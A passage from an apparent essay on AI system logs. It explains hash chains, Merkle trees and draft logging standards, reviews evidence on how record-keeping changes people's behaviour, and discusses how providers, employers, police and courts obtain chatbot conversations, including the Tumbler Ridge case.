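Somebody could still change an entry after it is logged. The usual defence starts with hashes. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 32-byte code, called a hash. If one character of the text changes, so does the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

A separate hash for each entry would not help much, because whoever edits an entry can compute a new hash for it. A hash chain makes each hash depend on the one before:

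h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with entry i. For the refund log, the steps are:

1. The software starts from a fixed public value, h(0).
2. It hashes h(0) together with the customer's complaint and stores the result as h(1).
3. It hashes h(1) together with the order lookup and stores the result as h(2).
4. It goes on in the same way for the refund request, the approval and the payment, which gives h(3), h(4) and h(5).

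So h(5) depends on every word of all five entries. If a manager later changes the approval entry from employee-17 to employee-23, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value for h(4) that doesn't match the stored one. If the manager has also replaced h(4), the mismatch appears at h(5) instead. Deleting an entry also causes a mismatch.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, uses a chain like this and adds a sequence number to every row. Its checking tool recomputes the chain from the start and reports where the first break is and whether it is a missing number, a wrong link or an altered row. The design also allows the operator to erase old content without breaking the chain.

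A manager with full control of the database can still change the approval entry and recompute h(4) and h(5) in a fraction of a second, after which the whole log will pass the check. They can also delete the payment entry at the end, which leaves a shorter but valid chain. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash kept outside the system. If the seller's lawyer had received h(5) on 12 May, the manager's new h(5) would not match it.

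### Merkle trees

Confirming that one entry belongs to a very long chain is slow, because the court must recompute every hash from that entry to the end. In a log of a million entries, that takes half a million steps on average. Even if the marketplace supplied only a 32-byte hash in place of each later entry, it would have to send about 16 megabytes.

A Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much quicker by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the software first hashes each one to get H1 to H8. It hashes H1 and H2 together to get H12, does the same for the other pairs, and repeats the process until a single hash remains, the root:

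```
                     Root
             /                 \
         H1234                 H5678
        /     \               /     \
     H12       H34         H56       H78
    /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4     H5   H6   H7   H8
```

Suppose a court already holds the root and the marketplace wants to prove that entry 3 is in the log. It sends the court the entry and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The court then does the following:

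1. It hashes entry 3 to get H3.
2. It combines H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. It combines H12 with H34 to get H1234.
4. It combines H1234 with H5678 and compares the result with the root.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log when somebody computed the root. The court never sees the text of the other seven entries.

Eight entries need three hashes because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Twenty doublings give 1,048,576, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach worked out how to use such trees for logs that keep growing. *Right to History* (2026) reports that their proof took only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

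A tree can also show that entries were added to a log without changing the earlier ones. Suppose the court stored H1234 as the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The marketplace sends the court H5678 and the new root. If hashing H1234 with H5678 gives the new root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Logs of other lengths need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

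### Who holds the latest hash

These methods work only if someone other than the operator holds the latest hash or root. *Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) grades the integrity of evidence from none, through append-only and hash-chained, to signed. But a signature shows only that the key holder vouched for the entries, so a marketplace that holds the key can sign a false version. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log under the operator's control may give some evidence of tampering, but everyone must still trust the operator.

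Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta worked on the same problem in 1991, when they wanted to prove the date of a digital document. A time-stamping company could issue a certificate, but a dishonest company could backdate it. They linked each certificate to the previous ones, so the company could not backdate one without contradicting certificates that other customers already held. The firm they founded, Surety, later printed a hash every week in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*, so anyone rewriting the record would also have had to replace copies of the newspaper in libraries around the world.

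In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey addressed a different threat, an intruder who takes over the computer that keeps the log. In their scheme, the computer protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from it by a one-way calculation and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key and can't forge the morning's entries without detection. A separate trusted machine keeps the starting key so that it can check the log later. The scheme offers little protection against an operator who controls both machines.

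The biggest working example is Certificate Transparency, which protects the certificates that browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Companies that issue certificates sometimes make mistakes or get hacked, and a false certificate lets an attacker impersonate a bank. Certificate Transparency records certificates in public logs structured as Merkle trees, where the bank can look for any it never requested. According to *Right to History*, it now covers billions of certificates, so scale is no obstacle to using the method for AI logs.

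Most AI logs can't be made public, but an organisation can publish their hashes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* describes publishing hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, while the organisation keeps the sensitive records. It also mentions time-stamping services and transparency logs as alternatives, each of which requires trusting a different party. Emailing the hashes to a regulator or a customer's lawyer could serve the same purpose, because the email would be dated.

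Timing also matters, because if the marketplace sends out a hash once a day at midnight, a manager can still rewrite the 12 May refund at six that evening. Witnesses also need to compare the roots they receive, since an operator could keep two internally valid logs and send the root of one to the regulator and the root of the other to the seller's lawyer.

### Missing and false entries

Even a perfect chain with an honest witness protects only the events recorded in it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal. The system guarantees the integrity of the events it receives, but not that it will receive every event.

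Zhao gives a simple proof that better cryptography can't close this gap. The proof compares two cases. In the first, a company's agent sent ten emails, all with approval. In the second, it also sent an eleventh without approval, and the company left that email out of the log. The company hands over the same ten entries in both cases, with the same signatures and hashes, and any witness holds the same root. An auditor who has only this material can't tell the two cases apart.

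A single unapproved email can refute the claim that the agent always had approval for its emails, but Zhao shows that supporting the claim takes independent records that would have revealed any violation. The mail server's log would settle whether the claim is true if the company couldn't edit the log and every email had to pass through the server.

Entries that are false from the start pose the same problem. If the marketplace's software writes "approved by employee-17" when nobody approved anything, the hash chain will preserve the false entry. Zhao cites a preprint that tested 28 injected omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent's own software kept flagged none of them, while a log outside that software flagged all 28. The two-worlds argument predicts this result, but the test was small, and an outside log can only catch events that reach it.

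A system can require some actions to be logged before they take effect. Certificate Transparency works partly because the main browsers reject new certificates that lack signed receipts from its logs, so an unlogged certificate is nearly useless. A payment service could likewise refuse any refund request that lacked a receipt from an outside log. The marketplace could still log a false reason, but it couldn't refund the €480 without creating an entry. This wouldn't work for an action that needs no other party's cooperation, such as reading a file on the company's own computer.

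### The draft standards

The two draft standards, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, set out what AI systems should log, partly to help providers meet the logging duty in the EU AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard, supplies the technical content, while prEN 18229-1, the European one, builds on it and maps it to the Act. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a European standard, the law presumes that products which follow it meet the corresponding requirements.

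The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 largely lets the provider choose which events to log, but the provider must base the choice on risk and justify the criteria in the technical documentation. The draft groups the triggers for logging under ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These include user requests and their outcomes, software errors, possible attacks, signs of bias and drift in the model's behaviour. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what entries should record about an error, including the failed operation, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. The log should also include user identities where privacy permits.

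Choosing what to log based on risk is sensible, since a translation tool and a medical device pose different dangers. It also lets the provider decide what counts as a complete log, and according to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which should help if providers take it seriously.

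The ISO/IEC draft's wording on tampering is weaker. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Under the draft's general clauses, an organisation shall identify its requirements for integrity and confidentiality, but checks that log data are accurate, complete and free of tampering are only among the steps that logging "can include". Those clauses don't specify a method or call for an outside witness, so a provider could plausibly satisfy them with access controls on its own database.

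The European draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which is much broader than what a hash chain provides. A vendor who advertises a log with "cryptographic integrity" usually means only that nobody can change it unnoticed, but a buyer could easily assume that the log is also accurate and complete. The draft defines traceability more narrowly than a person in a dispute might hope. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A refund agent could meet that requirement on 12 May even if the seller could not find out why €480 was missing.

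Neither text was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage, and *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, still lists the standard's European version as a final draft. The text may therefore differ from the one that national bodies voted on between November 2025 and February 2026. The other text, the European draft, is at an earlier stage. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, have adopted exceptional measures to speed up their AI standards, and some of those standards may skip the last formal vote as a result.

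## Whether record-keeping changes how people behave

People who know that a log exists may change how they behave. Supporters of logging expect them to behave better, because someone could use the record against them. Critics expect them to move their misconduct to where it won't be logged, or to stop saying things they have a right to say. Researchers have found evidence for both views, though most of it comes from settings other than AI.

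Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the respondents, 87% said that their organisation automatically records information about its system. In the survey, 22% said that employees had changed their behaviour after record-keeping began, and 23 of the 100 said that employees had tried to resist or evade it. In 16% of cases, the organisation had to record information it would have preferred not to.

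Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the change positive. One described colleagues who took more care over customers' details, but others described staff who did less work or "became depressed and less focused". In one organisation, employees altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. A log of every edit would have exposed this, so the case partly supports keeping better logs.

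Each of these figures rests on people's impressions of their colleagues. Successful evasion is hard to notice, so 23 may be too low. But some of what respondents called evasion may have been confusion, since one of them attributed it to employees' poor computer skills. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how the same staff would have behaved without the records.

### Work that fits the record

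Chappidi and colleagues call the wider process "accountability capture". An organisation that keeps records in order to answer to somebody has to reorganise its work so that it can be recorded, and this reorganisation has effects of its own. They build on Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that computers can track an activity only after people have reshaped it to suit the computer. Agre described five phases, which would look like this for the marketplace's refunds:

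1. Analysis: the marketplace divides a refund into units, such as a complaint, a request, an approval and a payment.
2. Articulation: it decides how these units may follow one another.
3. Imposition: it makes staff work in that order, with those units.
4. Instrumentation: it installs software to record each unit, and staff start to work with the record in mind.
5. Elaboration: managers analyse the records, combine them with others and adjust the rules.

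Suppose employee-17 used to ask a colleague about doubtful refunds, and the colleague sometimes remembered that the same customer had reported two other broken grinders. The new procedure has an approval button but no place for this conversation. The employee may stop asking, which will make the log look tidier but the decisions worse. Or the employee may keep asking, and the log will omit the step that mattered most. Agre warned of this second problem, that an organisation may mistake the prescribed procedure for what people actually do.

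Evasion can also lead to more recording. Chappidi and colleagues describe employers who check office attendance by counting badge swipes at the door. Some employees responded by "coffee badging": swiping in, staying briefly and going home. Amazon then redefined an office visit as at least two hours, a rule that an employer can enforce only by also recording when people leave.

Staff have a stronger motive to evade a log if managers also use it to judge them. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation used its records to monitor or improve staff performance. Only 18% agreed that data reuse was a concern for their record-keeping.

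### When nobody reacts to the log

A hospital trial comes close to separating the effect of a log from the effect of somebody reading it, which a survey can't do. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied a large academic medical centre whose monitoring system flagged staff who opened the records of patients they weren't treating. Between January and July 2018 it flagged 444 employees. The researchers randomly chose 219 of them to receive an email that night and didn't contact the other 225. The email said that the hospital had identified the access, knew of no work-related reason for it, and regarded unauthorised access as a privacy violation.

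Only four of the warned employees (2%) committed another violation before the trial ended, compared with 90 of the others (40%). Those 90 people committed 326 further violations, 313 of them involving the same patient's record as before. The hospital postponed all discipline until after the trial, so the warned employees changed their behaviour before anyone had punished them.

The same system logged both groups in equal detail, yet two in five of the employees who received no email reoffended. This is strong evidence that a log has little effect on people who have broken a rule and seen nothing happen. It is weaker evidence about everyone else, because the trial included only people the system had already caught, and the log may have deterred many of their colleagues from ever looking.

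The trial may overstate the effect. It measured success only by the log, so if a warned employee asked a friend on the right ward to look instead, it would have counted this as good behaviour. The email may also have worked by teaching the rule to people who didn't know it, in which case fear of being caught mattered less. MedPath's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, a registry entry, lists the company Protenus as the trial's sponsor, and Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article* identifies Culbertson as the company's chief executive and co-founder. The write-up is also careless in places. Its title calls the trial nonrandomised although the method was random selection, and the text describes a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another paper. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap as large as 2% versus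 40%.

It's less clear how much the threat of punishment adds. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed staff at one medical centre in Taiwan. The more monitoring they perceived, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to comply. Perhaps people who feel closely watched mostly intend to comply already, so punishment adds little. But the survey used a convenience sample and measured intentions, which may differ from behaviour.

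### Misconduct that the log doesn't cover

Since 18 December 2017, the US government has required nearly all large trucks to carry an electronic device that logs the driver's working hours. Drivers used to keep paper logbooks, which were easier to falsify. Tired drivers cause crashes, and the Department of Transportation had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

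Scott, Balthrop and Miller tested this with records of millions of roadside inspections and with crash counts from before and after the federal mandate for truck monitoring devices (*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, 2021). They measured how much small carriers changed after December 2017 and subtracted the change at eight large carriers, which had installed the devices years earlier and so were little affected by the mandate (University of Arkansas, *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*). This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups alike, such as a hard winter.

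The devices reduced violations of the limits on working hours by 43% among carriers with a single truck, but those carriers' violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. Drivers who earn more by covering more miles could no longer work extra hours unnoticed, and many of them apparently drove faster instead. Criminologists call it offence displacement when closer monitoring of one offence leads people to commit another.

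The shift may have led to deaths, because unsafe driving is much more strongly linked to fatal crashes than fatigue is. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to those at large carriers. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported increases of 11.6% for the smallest carriers and 9% for those with two to 20 trucks, but Scott and colleagues write only that crashes "may have increased".

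The evidence for displacement isn't conclusive. Inspectors who found fewer hours violations may have looked harder for speeding, which would raise the number of recorded speeding violations even if driving hadn't changed. The crash counts don't depend on what inspectors look for, but they cover less than nine months after the mandate. Single-truck carriers also differ from the eight giant carriers in many ways besides their devices. Still, the crash figures are strong evidence against the original forecast, because a safety measure that worked as planned should have noticeably reduced crashes.

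Enforcement seems to have mattered as well. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the worst hours violations fell by about 36% shortly after the mandate, and by more than 50% once the regulator enforced it strictly. More trucks probably had devices by then, which may account for part of the difference. But stricter enforcement of the hours rules did not relieve the pressure to cover more miles, and unsafe driving remained above its pre-mandate level.

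Employers also put the trucking devices to a second use, as happened with the records in Chappidi and colleagues' survey. According to the LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes*, companies built their own surveillance around the mandated equipment, since they had to buy it anyway.

### Speaking for the record

The truck drivers and hospital staff were breaking rules, but a record can also affect people who are doing nothing wrong, especially if it contains their words. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates.

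Federal Reserve staff had taped meetings of the Federal Open Market Committee since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had typed up the tapes before recording over them and had kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later did the same for new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would no longer test half-formed ideas on each other.

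Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared what members said in the four years before and after this discovery. They followed the 19 people who were on the committee at the time and separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members present their views of the economy, which they have usually prepared. In the second, they debate what to do about interest rates and react to the chairman's proposal. The average member changed as follows:

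| Per meeting | Prepared discussion of the economy | Debate on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | Up 10% (weak evidence) | Up 30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers cited | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members came with more data, spoke at greater length and questioned each other less. Some of this could have other causes. The Fed began lightly editing transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interjections, and the economy was changing too. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans. Both groups faced the same economy and presumably the same editors, but newcomers had more to gain or lose from what outsiders thought of them.

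The newcomers reacted more than colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed. They cut their questions in the policy debate by a further 52% of the earlier average, and they became less likely to voice dissent from Greenspan's proposal. In the prepared part, they cited more numbers and raised a wider range of topics. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a made-up date, October 1990, nearly all of these differences disappeared.

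Greenspan was therefore right about the effect on debate, but he overlooked the benefit of better preparation. After 1993, other committee members, and Greenspan in particular, also took up more of the topics that newcomers raised. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. That conclusion depends on treating influence over topics as a sign of useful information. They did not test whether the committee set better interest rates.

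Formal votes are harder to interpret. According to the Cato Institute's *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank*, Fed governors in Washington cast 204 of the 373 dissenting votes from 1957 to 1993, but only four of 76 from 1994 to 2013. Published transcripts don't easily explain the drop, because the Fed also published the words of the other members, the regional Fed bank presidents, and they continued to dissent.

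The committee had been taped for about 20 years before its debate changed. The recording stayed the same, so the change came from members' knowledge that outsiders would one day read what they said. The hospital's email had a similar effect on people whose conduct had been much worse.

Ordinary people also adjust to an audience. *Observer Effect in Social Media Use* (Saha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) examined the Facebook activity of more than 300 people who had agreed to share it with researchers. The researchers used an average of 82 months of earlier posts to predict how each person would normally have behaved, then compared the prediction with what the person did in the five months after joining the study. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI* (2025), Saha recalls that some participants posted less often, expressed fewer emotions and tried to use more "appropriate"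 language. These participants were volunteers, so people who mind monitoring more may react more strongly. *The Extended Chilling Effect of Facebook*, based on 28 interviews and an experiment with 80 people, found that people also adjust their offline behaviour to avoid looking bad to an online audience.

### What people tell a chatbot that keeps records

Saha argues that chatbot users would become more guarded if they believed that someone was recording and studying their conversations. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, lists self-censorship among the concrete harms that uncertain confidentiality already causes. Both claims are plausible, but people seem to tell chatbots a great deal despite their doubts about confidentiality.

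*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. About 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents generally doubted that theirs would stay private. Yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and more than a third had discussed their finances. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. CyberInsider reports that the survey covered 1,944 American adults in June 2026. It also reports that DuckDuckGo markets itself as a more private way to use AI, so the company benefits from such findings.

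None of this rules out self-censorship, because a survey of what people disclosed can't capture the questions they decided not to ask. Collections of real conversations have the same limitation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) points out that people who contribute to them may behave differently because they know they are part of a study.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to a direct test. In it, 127 people talked to a chatbot on two days, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. For half of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember the conversation. For the rest, it introduced itself as a "friendly companion" that would remember, and on the second day it displayed the first day's chat.

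When the chatbot asked about loneliness on the first day, people were more comfortable with the stranger than with the companion, by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale. One person who talked to the companion reported keeping some answers vague, and another withheld names. But when people had already chatted with the chatbot about books and cooking, the difference in comfort disappeared, and they were keener to keep talking to the companion. On questions about loneliness, people wrote an average of 86 words to the stranger and 73 to the companion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their ratings of their own honesty didn't differ significantly either.

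These results suggest that a chatbot's memory makes people a little uneasy about sensitive subjects, at least at first. They don't isolate the effect of records, because the two chatbots also had different personalities. A cleaner test would give everyone the same chatbot and tell only half of them who could read the log. Cox and colleagues logged every message in both groups for debugging and word counts, including those the stranger had promised to forget, but didn't read them. The participants were therefore responding to what the chatbot told them about its memory.

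Memory can also increase disclosure. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) examines AI agents that carry details from one session to the next, in what appear to be simulated conversations. For example, if a user once hinted at working nights in a hospital and the agent later mentions "your nursing shifts", the user may confirm it, and the agent then stores a definite fact instead of a hint. Removing such mentions from the agent's replies reduced later disclosure. However, simulated users have no employer or spouse to fear, so the experiment shows how conversation draws out facts but doesn't test whether fear would stop people from disclosing them.

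Many people may disclose so much because they aren't thinking about the record. *Disclose with Care* (2026) had 188 people answer a chatbot's questions on a sensitive topic, and some could revise the transcript at the end. Those given an AI editing tool left fewer personal details in it, without making the interview less useful. Commercial chatbots seldom prompt users to reconsider what they disclose. Of five assistants that IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* discusses, only Google's Gemini prominently warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. If more services did so, users would be better informed, and self-censorship, which is hard to find today, might become common.

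### When a log deters and when it displaces

A rough calculation helps explain why logging alone deters so little. Suppose employee-17 is tempted to approve false refunds for a friend. The log records 99% of approvals, a reviewer looks at one entry in 50, and the marketplace acts on half of the false refunds the reviewer sees. The chance that a false refund has consequences is 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.5, or about 1%. If the log recorded only 80% of approvals, the chance would be 0.8%, a difference the employee would hardly notice. But if software checked every entry, the chance would be about 50% with the better log and 40% with the worse one. Employees also have to know about the checks to be deterred by them. The hospital's system caught the unwarned staff every time, but they had no reason to expect it.

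Displacement depends on what alternatives people have and whether they still have a reason to use them. If the marketplace expects forty refunds an hour and counts approvals, employee-17 can meet the target by approving requests unread, and every entry will look correct. Staff at a company that logs its official AI assistant may paste confidential files into a private chatbot account on their phones. Or someone may leave the dishonest step to an AI system, a temptation researchers have studied in separate experiments. More detailed logs of the official system would not reveal any of this. The marketplace would do better to lower the quota and check a sample of refunds with the sellers, much as Scott and colleagues looked at crashes as well as hours.

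The risk of silencing people depends largely on what the log contains and who will read it. The hospital stopped most repeat snooping using only data on who had opened which record and when. The Fed published what members said, and they asked fewer questions in the policy debate, with the sharpest drop among newcomers. An employee who wants to ask the company's AI assistant whether an instruction from the boss is legal has little to fear from a log entry that shows only that they used it at 10:14, but has good reason to keep quiet if the boss can read the question.

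## What AI logs reveal about people and who can obtain them

AI logs can contain sensitive personal information. Many of the ChatGPT users whom Tran and colleagues surveyed had discussed their health or finances with it. Chatbots encourage detail because they give better advice to people who explain their whole situation, whereas a search engine needs only a few words. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. In that discussion, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, noted that AI companies may keep what they infer about users as well as what users type.

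The logs also contain information about people who never used the system. When a man asks a chatbot how to help his sister leave a violent husband, the log records details about her and her husband without either's consent.

Agents can add material to a log that the user never typed. An AI tool connected to someone's email, workplace messages or browser may reach private correspondence, screenshots and login credentials, and O'Shaughnessy warned that users may not realise how much it can access. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find the date of her dental appointment, and it opens twenty emails, including one from a friend who has just had a miscarriage. A log complete enough to reconstruct the run would include the friend's email.

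The policy analyst Sydney Saubestre points out in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) that several months of detailed chats can identify a person even if names are deleted. For example, a job, a small town and a child's rare illness may together be enough to identify someone.

### Who answers and who is exposed

The main argument for logging AI systems is that it helps hold providers and deployers accountable, but most of what the logs contain is about users and the people they mention. A log of one conversation with the bank's mortgage chatbot shows what the chatbot recommended, which the bank has to answer for. It may also show the customer's salary, her divorce and her former husband's debts. A customer who complains may gladly accept this exposure because the conversation is her best evidence, but the bank's logs also hold the conversations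 of thousands of customers who never complain.

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT logs in the ordinary course of business, according to the National Law Review. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* reports that a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in only 12 public court cases over two years. The true number is probably higher, since much evidence never becomes public, but almost none of these logs will ever help anyone hold OpenAI to account. In the two cases that TechSpot describes at length, the chats were evidence about the person who wrote them, and OpenAI was not on trial.

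The mismatch is only partial, because users sometimes have to answer for their conduct too. A fraudster who gets an agent to write fake invoices can't reasonably object that the log was meant for judging the agent's developer. A provider also can't show that it gave a suicidal user a proper warning without revealing something of what the user wrote. The mismatch is therefore a weak argument against ever keeping content. But the people in the log usually have no say in who else can obtain it, so the mismatch is a much stronger reason to ask who can.

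### The provider's reviewers and the employer

The provider's staff may be the first outsiders to read a conversation. OpenAI uses software to detect conversations that may involve dangerous behaviour, and its staff can review them. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company may contact the police. TechSpot describes a case in Palm Beach County, Florida, where a ChatGPT user, Darren Zhou, repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, and local police then identified the woman and found that Zhou had been sending her anonymous messages. He was charged with stalking and making electronic threats, pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation.

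Here the review probably protected someone who appeared in the log without her knowledge. But software that looks for threats also has to process the conversations of people who make no threats, and OpenAI hasn't published how often it reports users. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. No court has tested that claim yet.

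Employers have an easier route, because the company is the provider's customer when staff use a workplace account. Its administrators may be able to export the text of conversations, as Anthropic's enterprise customers can. Staff who use a public chatbot at work may not have privacy either, since the employer may monitor its own network. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. The government's automated security software flagged the uploads, and officials reviewed whether they had done any harm. Accountability worked as intended here, even for a senior official, but the same kind of software could also flag a clerk who pastes in a letter from the boss and asks whether to see a lawyer.

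### Police requests

Police can ask an AI provider for a suspect's conversations. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) explains how this works in Canada. An officer who reasonably suspects an offence can first demand that a company preserve data, without going to a judge. To obtain the data, police normally need a production order, which requires a judge or justice to find reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed an offence and that the data will provide evidence of it. With a warrant, police can also search a phone or laptop and read the chats there without involving the provider.

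Lee, a Canadian lawyer, sees a strong argument that Canada's constitution protects chatbot conversations against unreasonable searches, but she knows of no appeal court that has directly decided the question. Such protection would control how police obtain chats, but they could still obtain them.

Such requests are still rare. OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025. That is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but more than four times the number of accounts a year earlier.

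These requests usually start with a suspect, but police can also start with a prompt and ask who wrote it. Abdalla describes a US child-safety investigation in which an anonymous suspect had shared some of his ChatGPT prompts with an undercover FBI officer. The government asked OpenAI to identify the user who had typed them. Abdalla considers this request appropriately narrow, and it helped solve a disturbing case. But a government could use the same method to look for everyone who had asked a chatbot how to organise a protest. That would work only if the provider had chosen to keep the prompts and could link them to accounts.

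### Opponents in court

People who sue a company may have to give it their AI chats. In 2023 a teenager identified as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that their platforms had contributed to social media addiction and mental health problems. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. The companies could have used this to suggest that the family was after money. R.K.C. later settled with three of the companies and dropped the case against Meta. One of his lawyers said the messages had not affected the outcome.

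People can also lose control of their chats through a lawsuit they aren't part of. In the copyright litigation that The New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a court upheld an order requiring the company to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* includes the objection that the users "have no stake in this case".

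Conversations with a lawyer normally have much stronger protection, because attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications out of evidence if their purpose is to get legal advice. *United States v. Heppner* tested whether this privilege also covers conversations with a chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a finance executive charged with securities fraud, had used Claude to work out possible defences and later shared the results with his lawyers. In February 2026 a federal court in New York ruled that prosecutors could have these notes. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) presents the ruling as a warning to other users.

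Judge Jed Rakoff found that there was no lawyer-client relationship because Claude is not a lawyer. He also found that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, including government authorities. Sending the notes to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit, but Rakoff found that it didn't apply because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the notes did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. The result might have been different if the lawyers had told him to use Claude.

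The first reason is hard to dispute under existing law, but the argument from the privacy policy is weaker. Email providers also reserve the right to hand data to the authorities, and courts don't usually conclude that an email to a lawyer has lost its privilege for that reason. In the same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a woman representing herself hand over her work with ChatGPT. It treated the chatbot as a tool she had used to prepare her case, rather than a person she had revealed it to. The two rulings are compatible, because a person without a lawyer does the lawyer's work themselves. But it would be odd if Heppner's own notes had less protection because he had hired a lawyer.

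### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She had described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI's staff debated whether to alert the police and decided against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), an article on an AI news blog. She set up a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

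On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. OpenAI has since promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to refer potential threats to the police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

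Survivors, victims' families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI and Altman in California for negligence. The victims and families also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the shooter. The defendants asked the court to seal the chats, which means keeping them out of the public file. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected each of their three arguments:

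| OpenAI's argument for sealing | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Canadian police are still investigating | The police had not asked for sealing, and the province opposed it |
| The US Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of users' communications | OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, or that OpenAI cannot consent to disclosure |
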